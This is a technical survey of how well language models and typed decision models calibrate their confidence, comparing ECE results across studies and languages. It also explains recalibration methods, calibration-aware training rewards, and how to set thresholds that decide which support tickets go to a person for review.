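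On the emergency notes, the models with at least 4 billion parameters were almost always right but somewhat underconfident. Clef-27B classified all 300 notes correctly with an average confidence of 0.927, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073. On the misleading pairs, it made 23 mistakes but had a lower ECE of 0.025, so ECE alone can give the wrong impression of where a model is more reliable.

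Delaunay also tested whether training a model for decisions improves its calibration. The test compared Tev1-4B with Qwen3.5-4B, the language model it is built on, by asking Qwen3.5-4B for a single letter and reading its token probabilities. Tev1-4B was more accurate on all three sets, but the two models had nearly the same ECE on misleading pairs (0.030 for both) and on emergency notes (0.108 and 0.107). Tev1-4B was better calibrated at detecting prompt injections, with an ECE of 0.045 against 0.101.

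Token probabilities can be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on another. Gemma4-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.003 on emergency notes and 0.286 on ordinary sentence pairs, even though its probabilities were read in the same way for both.

### Language models

*Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* (2025), the widest comparison of language models, tests 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It compares token probabilities, confidence stated as a number, and uncertainty expressed in words. Uncertainty expressed in words was better calibrated than the other two and better at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. The models judged their uncertainty better on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required knowledge. Accurate models did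 not always give reliable confidence, and a well-calibrated model could still be poor at ranking its wrong answers below its correct ones.

Two newer models did well at stating numerical confidence on easier questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and dropped one whose answer was in dispute. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. But DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight, and with about ten answers per bin, chance alone can produce calibration errors of this size.

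In the same study, measured calibration changed with how confidence was requested and how answers were labeled. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek in a separate request how likely its answer was to be right, its average confidence fell to 0.776, below its accuracy of 0.909. Rewording that request moved the confidence values for 4% to 9% of the two models' answers across a threshold of 0.8. Before the researchers checked the labels by hand, four right answers from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet counted as wrong, which made both models look more overconfident than they were.

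Agreement among repeated answers was a poorer guide to correctness than stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues sampled three more answers to each question. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new answers repeated the original mistake.

Stated confidence can also fall much less than accuracy when questions get harder. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier score. Its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not improve, which means that its average level of confidence improved but its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. When they moved the trained model to a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

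Predicting real events is a harder test, because no model can have memorized the outcome. According to Sharma and colleagues, Nel (2025) tested models on prediction market questions that were settled after the models' training data ended, and found that they were systematically overconfident.

Jev compares more favorably with language models that state their confidence as a number than with those whose probabilities a tester reads directly. In a preregistered study reviewed by Tang and Zheng, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared Jev with language models on social science labelling tasks. Jev was better calibrated than most of the models were when they stated their confidence, but worse than the best three, and some cheap models overtook it after a simple rescaling. On one task about empathy, Jev was highly confident even though it did little better than always giving the most common answer. These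 results are consistent with the tie Deußer and colleagues found between Jev and Qwen, because the two comparisons concern different sources of confidence.

### Differences between languages

Grimbly found larger calibration errors than most of the studies that tested models in English. It used two prompts for the exam questions in 16 African languages, one to obtain token probabilities and one to ask for a confidence. On the questions where both prompts gave a usable answer, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for verbalized confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated.

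The two prompts produced the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions, so part of the gap could have come from differences in the answers. But verbalized confidence was worse even where the answers matched. On a second task, judging whether one sentence implied another, the signals differed little.

As with AUROC, the comparison with English depends on how hard the English questions are. On all the exam questions, the ECE of the token probabilities was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, but it was 0.09 lower when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions. The models answered many of those questions wrongly and with high confidence.

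The effect of language on Jev's calibration seems to depend on the task. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev a reading test in 122 language varieties, and its accuracy ranged from 97.2% in English to 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. The ECE pooled across languages was only 0.015, so Jev's average confidence was close to its average accuracy, but overconfidence in some languages may have offset underconfidence in others. On a test of sentence inference in English, French and 16 African languages, the ECE was 0.165.

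Brom and Weigang cite a study of regional languages in Indonesia in which Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) did not grow, but its confidence values became worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. A company that checked only the ECE in those languages would miss this decline.

### Which disagreements are real

Deußer and colleagues found Jev mostly overconfident, while Sharma and colleagues found it mostly underconfident. Both groups tested Jev 1.13.0 and computed ECE from the top probability in 15 bins, so neither the version nor the main measure explains the conflict. The labels explain part of it. The emotion dataset takes its labels from hashtags, which are often wrong, and wrong labels make a system look more overconfident than it is. Labels computed from rules avoid this problem.

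Easy questions, by contrast, push results toward underconfidence, because any confidence below 1 counts as underconfident when a system gets every question right. Jev was nearly perfect on several of Sharma and colleagues' questions. But it was also underconfident on ticket priority, where it made mistakes, so easy questions don't fully explain the difference between tasks. Making Jev's probabilities more extreme would have improved its calibration on those tickets and worsened it on the emotion labels.

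Results also vary with wording. When Sharma and colleagues restated the priority rule in several fair ways, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points. If its confidence had stayed the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have varied by 24 points too. Deußer and colleagues used a single wording for each dataset, so their results don't show how much another wording would have changed them.

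Reports on Laya differ in a similar way. Brom and Weigang cite a study that found a version tuned for typed decisions uniformly underconfident. Sharma and colleagues tested that version and an English one, and found mostly overconfidence on questions with low accuracy. In Delaunay's tests, Laya was overconfident on the misleading sentence pairs, where it was right 73.7% of the time. Its confidence doesn't fall far enough when a task is too hard for it, so whether it appears overconfident or underconfident depends heavily on which tasks a tester picks.

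Differences in accuracy also explain much of the dispute about verbalized confidence. A model that always states 0.92 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 on trivia questions that it answers correctly 91% of the time. On questions that it answers correctly 35% of the time, its ECE is 0.57. DeepSeek's and Sonnet's confidence ranked their answers well, which a constant value could not do. But their low ECE on easy trivia doesn't contradict Grimbly's high ECE.

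Two studies disagree about which form of question gives better-calibrated probabilities, probably because they had different goals. In Deußer and colleagues' tests on public datasets, Jev's multiple-choice probabilities were better calibrated than its yes/no probabilities. Tang and Zheng report the reverse from a study that used Jev to simulate how a population would respond. Asking a yes/no question about each option and rescaling the answers to add up to 1 gave much better calibration. Questions in the public datasets have one right option, whereas people in a population choose different options, so a model trained to find the single right answer may put too much probability on the most popular one.

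### One version and a few weeks

Nearly all the calibration results for Jev are for version 1.13. In Tang and Zheng's review, which covers only the first nine days after the release, every paper on Jev that named a version had used 1.13. Later papers by Deußer and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues tested the same version.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of the options matters for versions 1.13 and 1.14. Each version answered 1,700 difficult questions with the options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Accuracy stayed near 50% and varied by less than two percentage points for each version, but individual answers were much less stable. Version 1.13 got 845 questions wrong in the original order and 1,076 wrong in at least one of the eight orders. For version 1.14, the figures were 840 and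 1,079.

So the two versions are almost equally sensitive to the order of the options. Song and colleagues compared the chosen options, not the probabilities, so their results don't show whether the calibration of version 1.13 also holds for 1.14.

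## Correcting a miscalibrated confidence

A support desk whose confidence values are too high can correct them in two ways. The first, recalibration, leaves the model unchanged and converts each confidence value to a new one, using a formula fitted on labelled tickets. It takes a few lines of code and works even when the desk can reach the model only through an API. The second is to train the model to report better values, which requires access to its weights.

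### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence value by the same number, T, and converts the result back with the sigmoid function σ:

new confidence = σ(ln(c/(1 − c)) / T).

A confidence of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.944. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds to 1.472, and the sigmoid of 1.472 is 0.813. Temperatures above 1 correct overconfidence by moving values towards 0.5, while temperatures below 1 move them away from 0.5, so a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.95 into 0.997.

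To find T, a program tries different values on labelled answers and keeps the one with the best score, usually the logarithmic score. The 1,000 tickets in the earlier worked example had confidence values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and accuracies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. The best temperature for them is about 1.39, which changes the confidence values to 0.89, 0.73 and 0.57. A single temperature can't correct all three levels exactly, because the answers at 0.95 need 1.34, those at 0.80 need 1.64, and those at 0.60 need no correction.

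When a model returns a list of probabilities, the program divides every option's score by the temperature T before it applies softmax, as in Brom and Weigang's formula. In the earlier example with scores of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of billing from 0.97 to 0.81. Applying the same temperature to the 0.97 alone would give 0.85, so a developer who reports a temperature should say which calculation it is for.

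### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits two numbers:

new confidence = σ(a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b).

The slope a scales the log-odds as 1/T does, and the intercept b shifts them all by the same amount. In the earlier spam example, a confidence of 0.70 that was calibrated at one company should have been 0.21 at another that received less spam. An intercept of −2.20 makes this correction. Temperature scaling can't, because dividing positive log-odds by T leaves them positive, so a value above 0.5 stays above 0.5.

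Isotonic regression fits a correction without assuming a formula for its shape. It computes the accuracy at each confidence level and goes through the levels from lowest to highest. Wherever accuracy falls from one level to the next, it merges the two and uses their combined accuracy, repeating this until accuracy no longer falls anywhere. If 80 of the 100 answers at confidence 0.60 had been right, accuracy would fall from 80% at that level to 70% at the next level, 0.80. Merging the two levels would give 290 right answers out of 400, so both confidence values would become 0.725.

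On the original worked example, the three methods give similar results:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Isotonic regression matches perfectly here because it copies the accuracies of the tickets it was fitted on, including any chance error in them. Only a test on other labelled tickets can show which correction is best.

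### How much labelled data a correction needs

Correcting confidence requires no fixed minimum number of labeled answers, but a method that fits more parameters needs more of them. Accuracy near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03 when measured on 200 answers and about 0.09 when measured on 20. Temperature scaling fits its single parameter to all 200 answers, while isotonic regression may have only 20 answers at some confidence levels.

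*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compares the three methods using fitting sets of 200 questions. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered school science and TruthfulQA questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Averaged over the 22 combinations of model and question set, the ECE on separate test questions was 0.343 before correction, 0.122 after temperature scaling, 0.055 after Platt scaling and 0.051 after isotonic regression.

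So 200 labels were enough to remove most of the error in every combination except the best-calibrated one, the largest Qwen2.5 model on science questions. Its ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033 with Platt scaling and to 0.028 with isotonic regression. When confidence is already well calibrated, random error in the fit can outweigh the improvement.

Temperature scaling did worse on average because some models were usually wrong and still stated high confidence. If every confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, temperature scaling can lower the values only to just above 0.5, so the ECE stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, which put its limit at 0.276, and its ECE after correction was 0.283. Eight of the 22 combinations ended up close to their limits.

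Platt scaling doesn't have this limit. For Gemma3-1B on science questions, ECE was 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. But the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.516), so the corrected values mostly reflect its overall accuracy of about a quarter.

### What the corrected values can be

The methods also differ in the range of their results:

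| Method | Numbers fitted | Possible results, for a confidence between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one | between 0 and 1, on the same side of 0.5 as before |
| Platt scaling | two | between 0 and 1 |
| Isotonic regression | one for each merged level | 0 to 1, including exactly 0 and 1 |
| Straight line | two | any number |

Isotonic regression returns a confidence of exactly 1 for the highest level if every answer at that level was right in the fitting data. With 20 such answers, an error rate of up to about 14% is still plausible. A developer can avoid an unjustified 1 by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each level, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22, or about 0.95.

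A straight line is the easiest of the four corrections to fit, but it is the only one that can give values outside the range 0 to 1. For the worked example, the best line is 0.976c − 0.039, which turns a confidence of 0.03 into −0.01. For an underconfident system, the line can exceed 1. If the system's answers at 0.60 are right 70% of the time and those at 0.80 are right 95% of the time, the line through these points turns 0.90 into 1.075. Clamping that to 1 would give the software a claim of certainty based only on extending the line beyond the data.

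Dividing log-odds by a temperature cannot correct a value that a system has already rounded to 1.00, because its log-odds are infinite and stay infinite after the division. *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) replaces values of 0 and 1 with values slightly inside the range before computing log-odds. This keeps the log-odds finite, but the corrected value then depends on the replacement. At a temperature of 2, replacing 1.00 with 0.995 gives 0.934, while replacing it with 0.999999 gives 0.999.

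Rounding has also discarded differences that the correction depends on. Values of 0.995 and 0.99999 both round to 1.00, but if they were left unrounded, the correction would change them to 0.934 and 0.997. One can still treat 1.00 as a separate level and replace it with the accuracy measured at that level, which would be 0.995 for Jev's Portuguese answers.

### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

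Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are strictly increasing, so they keep answers in the same order of confidence. AUROC therefore stays the same, and every cut-off on the new scale selects the same tickets as some cut-off on the old one. If a desk's confidence values don't separate its errors from its correct answers, recalibrating them this way won't help the desk find the errors.

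Platt scaling reverses the order of answers by confidence if the fitted slope is negative, which can happen when confidence carries almost no information. The slope was positive in all 22 of Shen's combinations, and Xu and colleagues use a formula that allows only positive slopes. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can give them the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and to one in the worst cases. A desk that wants to review the least confident tenth of its tickets may then find that a third of all its tickets share the lowest value.

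Models that return a list of probabilities are an exception. Applying a temperature to the whole list never changes which option ranks first for a ticket, but it can change how the tickets rank by confidence. Two tickets from an earlier example had probabilities of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.55, 0.45, 0.00). A temperature of 2 lowers their top probabilities to 0.46 and 0.53, so the second ticket now has the higher confidence. A developer who needs to keep the order can apply the temperature to the top probability alone.

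### Whether a correction carries over

The best correction for a model on one task can be far too weak on another. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A temperature of 0.97 leaves a confidence of 0.95 almost unchanged, while 8.94 lowers it to 0.58. The model's stated confidence was high on both sets, but its answers were right on 87.9% of the science questions and only 69.2% of the TruthfulQA questions.

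Shen also tried sharing temperatures across the 14 combinations of model and question set that a temperature could correct. A single temperature for all of them left an average ECE of 0.157, and one for each question set left 0.155. Fitting one for each combination lowered it to 0.072. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but the comparison didn't include one temperature per model for both question sets. The two values for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that sharing a temperature that way would have worked badly.

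The same stated confidence can also mean different things under different prompts. Xu and colleagues asked each mathematics question with five prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident, and fitted a separate intercept for each to account for this. They then combined the answers and recalibrated the result. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the ECE was 0.028, compared with 0.215 for a single neutral prompt. Agreement among five ordinary answers had a lower ECE, 0.017, but on a harder set its ECE was 0.213, compared with 0.056 for the combined method. All the corrections came from the same kind of problems as the test, so these figures don't show how well they would work on other kinds.

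Typed decision models vary in the same way. According to Brom and Weigang, Nandakishore (2026) found that a single temperature corrected the version of Laya tuned for typed decisions, which was underconfident throughout. No single temperature could correct Jev, which erred in opposite directions on emotion labels and ticket priorities. Brom and Weigang also warn that one temperature can correct most confidence values but fail near the top of the scale, where many programs set their cut-offs.

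A desk that handles several kinds of ticket should therefore test any correction on each kind separately, and fit a new one whenever the model, prompt or ticket mix changes. If one kind has too few labels to fit its own slope and intercept, the desk can compromise by using a shared slope and fitting only the intercept.

### Why rewarding right answers produces overconfidence

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For tasks with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

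Suppose one kind of ticket belongs to billing 70% of the time and to technical support 30% of the time. During training, a typed decision model draws a department at random from its own probabilities, and the reward is 1 if the department is correct and 0 otherwise. With calibrated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With probabilities of 1 and 0, it is 0.70. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty in billing, even though 30% of these tickets belong to technical support.

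Experiments support the calculation. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning for correctness alone made language models extremely overconfident in their decisions. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the right answers, gave better calibration, even on data unlike the training data.

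A small change to the reward removes the push towards certainty. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open imitation of Jev's training that subtracts the probability p of the chosen option from the usual reward:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − p.

If the model gives billing 0.9 and technical support 0.1, choosing billing earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and choosing technical support earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training therefore moves probability from billing to technical support until they reach 0.7 and 0.3, where both choices earn 0 on average. The average change to the model is exactly half the change from minimizing the Brier score directly.

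When developers know the right answer to every training example, they can minimize the Brier score without reinforcement learning. The reward is useful when they learn only how the chosen option turned out. For example, they may learn whether billing was the right department for a ticket, but if it wasn't, there may be no record of which department was.

*SanSi* (2026) compared the two approaches on the same typed decision model. Training with this reward after a short supervised start gave an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.093 for supervised training alone, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But the reward-trained model was slightly worse at recognizing questions whose evidence was missing, and gave firm answers to 21.6% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 17.5% for the supervised model.

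### RLCR: adding the Brier score to the reward

A language model that states its confidence in words needs a reward for both the answer and the number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c as the stated confidence, the reward is

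R = a − (c − a)².

A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. Stating 0.1 with the wrong answer would have earned −0.01. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − q) − (c − q)² = q² − (c − q)².

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals q, and the first is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The best policy is therefore to give that answer with a calibrated confidence.

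Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, a model could give an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect score. Under RLCR, that answer earns 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, earns 0.25 on average.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it would not work in place of the Brier score. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the honest one has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scores avoid this problem if correctness is given enough weight.

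They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on the other sets |
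|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it halved the untrained model's error to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large. On unfamiliar datasets, the model also assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so their confidences summed to more than 1.

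In a second experiment on mathematics, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 with a reward for correctness. The second model that rates answers had the same ECE as RLCR and ranked answers better (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but it requires running two large models.

RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the analysis and the reward separately to find out which caused the improvement. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the gain. Leaving out the analysis also shortens replies by more than half.

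### ConfTuner: scoring every confidence level

Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the confidence value that the model happened to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead use the probabilities of all the values it could have written. The model first answers a question, and the program reads its probabilities pᵢ for the tokens from 0 to 100 at the place where the confidence goes. The training loss is the average Brier score over these levels:

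loss = Σ pᵢ (i/100 − a)².

After a wrong answer, every confidence level above 0 adds to the loss in proportion to the probability the model gives it, and the highest levels add most. If answers of a given kind are right two thirds of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 67. ConfTuner requires only a record of whether each answer was right, so nobody has to supply the correct confidence.

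The program rescales the probabilities of the 101 tokens to add up to 1 before it computes the loss, so any probability the model gives to other text doesn't affect the loss. The training therefore doesn't guarantee a value in the range, and the deployed program still needs a grammar or a check.

The method was trained on HotpotQA with three models, and its effect varied widely. Each entry gives the ECE before and after training:

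| Model | HotpotQA | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.377 → 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.479 → 0.348 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.293 → 0.213 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

The same loss nearly eliminated Llama's calibration error on HotpotQA but left Qwen with an ECE of 0.421, even though both models trained on that kind of question. As with any proper score, the theorem behind the loss doesn't guarantee that a given training run will reach the best result.

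### Confidence values that training rarely reaches

Part of the difficulty for reinforcement learning is that models start out stating almost nothing but high confidence. The reward can't make a value more common unless the model sometimes writes it. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of values before training the confidence prior, and prove that the push on each value is proportional to how often the model already writes it:

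push on a value = its probability × (its average reward − the overall average reward).

On the earlier question, which a model solves 30% of the time, stating 0.9 earns −0.57 on average under the Brier score and stating 0.3 earns −0.21. If the model writes 0.9 in 99% of its replies and 0.3 in 1%, the push towards 0.3 is only 0.0036. If it wrote both equally often, the push would be 0.09, which is 25 times as strong. A model can therefore stay overconfident for a long time even though the reward favors the lower value.

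This helps explain why RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B in their test without improving its AUROC. The model moved between a few common confidence values until its average confidence was about right, but it used few different values for each question throughout training.

One remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each question, the developer samples 50 responses and computes the share that are right. The target confidence for a response is halfway between this share and the response's own score, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a question with a 30% success rate, right responses get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15. The average target is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30, the same as the success rate.

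Because the model solves many questions either every time or never, 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore uses the same number of responses for each target value. It trains the model on the confidence values of all responses but only on the reasoning of correct ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate mistakes. Across 16 question sets and five reinforcement learning methods, starting with CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

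The halfway targets are not fully calibrated. A model that could perfectly recognize its correct responses should give them a confidence of 1, not 0.65. The later reinforcement learning has to correct the rest.

### What is public about TypeSafe's training

Almeida contrasts TypeSafe's training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD), with training on human preferences and on checkable answers, and says its aim is "answers with epistemically honest probabilities". *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found no formal objective in the company's documents and no published calibration measurements. TypeSafe's primer describes RLCD as further training for a pretrained language model, which suggests that Jev started from one. TypeSafe hasn't named that model or published the reward, training data or architecture.

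The reward of correctness minus probability comes from an outside imitation, so it isn't evidence of what TypeSafe does. Tang and Zheng describe a study of another imitation, built on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The training raised its F1 score by about eight points, less than the advantage larger models had without such training.

Laya's training is easier to inspect. According to Brom and Weigang, its code combines a standard supervised loss with a reward built from three strictly proper scores. Yet Laya was overconfident on the misleading sentence pairs that Delaunay tested. Jev is well calibrated on many public datasets, but this doesn't show that RLCD works better than other training, because nobody outside the company can compare Jev with the same model trained differently.

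Customers can recalibrate a model without knowing how its maker trained it, and this can remove differences in calibration between training methods. Tang and Zheng report a comparison of two versions of a four-billion-parameter language model, one trained to return typed probabilities and the other to write its answer as text. After temperature scaling, both had an ECE of 0.050.

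## Deciding when to act on a confidence value

A calibrated confidence value lets the support desk decide which tickets the software forwards on its own and which a person reads first. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake is compared with the effort of a review.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let a wrong action cost E and a review cost R. If the software acts on a ticket with calibrated confidence c, it is wrong with probability 1 − c, so acting costs (1 − c)E on average. A review costs R whatever the answer, if we assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes. Acting is cheaper when

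(1 − c)E < R, which means c > 1 − R/E.

If a review costs 1 and a misrouted ticket costs 20, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Forwarding a ticket at 0.97 confidence costs 0.6 on average, which is less than a review, so the software should forward it. At 0.90, forwarding costs 2 on average, so a person should read the ticket. Brom and Weigang prove that no other rule based on confidence alone has a lower expected cost if the confidence is calibrated.

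Reviewers make mistakes, which lowers the threshold. If they misroute a share r of the tickets they read, a review costs R + rE on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − R/E − r. A 2% error rate lowers a threshold of 0.95 to 0.93.

Different actions need different confidence thresholds. If one wrong refund costs as much as 200 reviews, the threshold for paying a refund without review is 0.995. Jev's probabilities have two decimals, so only a value of 1.00 could meet this threshold.

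The formula can do harm when the confidence is not calibrated. Brom and Weigang tested it on requests to a virtual assistant, counting each mistake as equal to ten reviews, which gives a threshold of 0.90. Jev's total loss from mistakes and reviews was equal to 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 achieved by a threshold fitted to labelled requests. An open Laya model had a loss of 0.99, about the same as reviewing every request, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.79. When each mistake counted as 100 reviews, the Laya model without temperature scaling had a loss of 3.04 per request, three times the loss from having a person review every request.

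The gain from each extra review also shrinks quickly. Jev made 53 errors on 1,000 Portuguese requests. Reviewing the least confident tenth would have caught 32 of them, or one error for about every three reviews. Reviewing the next tenth would have caught one for about every six, and almost no errors would have remained after that.

### The same threshold on another scale

The threshold of 0.95 applies to the top probability. Jev's "confidence" field holds the rescaled score, so with five options the equivalent threshold is

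(5 × 0.95 − 1)/4 = 0.9375.

A developer who instead compares the rescaled score with 0.95 will act only when the top probability is above 0.96, as if a mistake were as bad as 25 reviews. With two options, the same error raises the threshold to 0.975, as if a mistake were as bad as 40 reviews. These errors are cautious, but they cause unnecessary reviews, and how many depends on the number of options.

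When a yes/no question returns only the probability of yes, the software should act if that probability is above 0.95 or below 0.05. With three or more options, no entropy threshold is equivalent to a threshold on the highest probability, because the two measures can rank tickets in different orders.

### Promising an accuracy

A desk may prefer to promise that at least 95% of the tickets it forwards without review go to the right department. To find a threshold that keeps this promise, it can label some tickets and count the errors above each candidate. In this invented example, the last column gives the chance of seeing so few errors if the true accuracy were only 95%:

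| Threshold | Tickets above it | Errors | Accuracy in the sample | Chance of so few errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 99% | 0.002 |
| 0.97 | 400 | 12 | 97% | 0.036 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 20 | 96% | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 30 | 95% | 0.55 |

The lowest threshold at which the sample reaches 95% accuracy is 0.90. Brom and Weigang call choosing this threshold the point rule. The rule leaves no margin for sampling error. If the true accuracy above 0.90 is slightly below 95%, a sample will still show 95% or more nearly half the time, and the search favors thresholds that did well in this sample by chance.

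A lower bound on accuracy allows for a lucky sample. If a system gets 570 of 600 answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be a little below 95%, so the sample does not support a promise of at least 95%. But a system with a true accuracy of 95% or less would get 388 or more of 400 answers right at most 3.6% of the time.

The promise also differs from the cost rule because it concerns an average. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 100 tickets, of which 10 are wrong. The average falls from 96% to 95%, which still meets the target. But if a mistake costs as much as 20 reviews, those 10 mistakes cost as much as 200 reviews, so reviewing the 100 tickets would be cheaper. A threshold chosen from counts, however, does not need calibrated confidence, because the counts depend only on how the confidence ranks the tickets.

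### Learn then Test

Learn then Test is a procedure for finding a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For the desk, it works like this:

1. Before looking at any labels, choose the accuracy to promise (95%), the acceptable risk of choosing a bad threshold (5%) and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. Label a random sample of tickets that played no part in training or recalibrating the model.
3. Start with the highest threshold. Count the tickets above it and the errors among them, and calculate the chance of so few errors if the true accuracy were only 95%.
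4. If that chance is at most 5%, the threshold passes. Move down to the next one and repeat.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails and use the lowest one that passed. If none passed, send every ticket to a person.

In the example, 0.99 and 0.97 pass but 0.95 fails, so the desk uses 0.97. It forwards 400 of the tickets in the sample, compared with 600 under the point rule.

Stopping at the first failure limits the risk of choosing a bad threshold to 5%. The desk can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on its list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the search continued after a failure, other bad thresholds could also pass by luck.

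The test requires a minimum number of labelled tickets even if the model makes no errors. A model with 95% accuracy has a 0.95ⁿ chance of getting n answers right in a row, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Promising 99% accuracy requires 299 tickets. Brom and Weigang give 58 and 298 for a closely related Bayesian rule, which in effect starts with one extra right answer. Only tickets above the threshold count toward these totals, so if half of all tickets are above it, the desk has to label about twice as many.

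Each error raises the number of tickets needed. To promise 95%, the desk needs 93 tickets if one is wrong and 124 if two are. Setting separate thresholds for many departments therefore takes many labelled tickets. Brom and Weigang tried a separate threshold for each of 59 predicted kinds of request, with about 17 labelled cases each. At a target of 99%, the point rule missed the target in 34% to 85% of the trials, and under the Bayesian rule the software never acted.

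### How often the promises held

To compare the rules, Brom and Weigang treated a set of labelled items, usually 2,000, as the whole population. They drew thousands of samples from it, used each sample to choose a threshold, and measured the accuracy above that threshold in the full set. A rule failed to meet its guarantee if it chose a bad threshold in clearly more than 5% of the samples.

They made 190 such evaluations, covering Jev and several versions of Laya in many languages and five kinds of task. The point rule broke its promise in 147 of them. Learn then Test kept it in all 190, but let the software decide fewer cases:

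| System | Evaluations | Bad thresholds, point rule | Bad thresholds, Learn then Test | Decided per 1,000, point rule | Decided per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29.0% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
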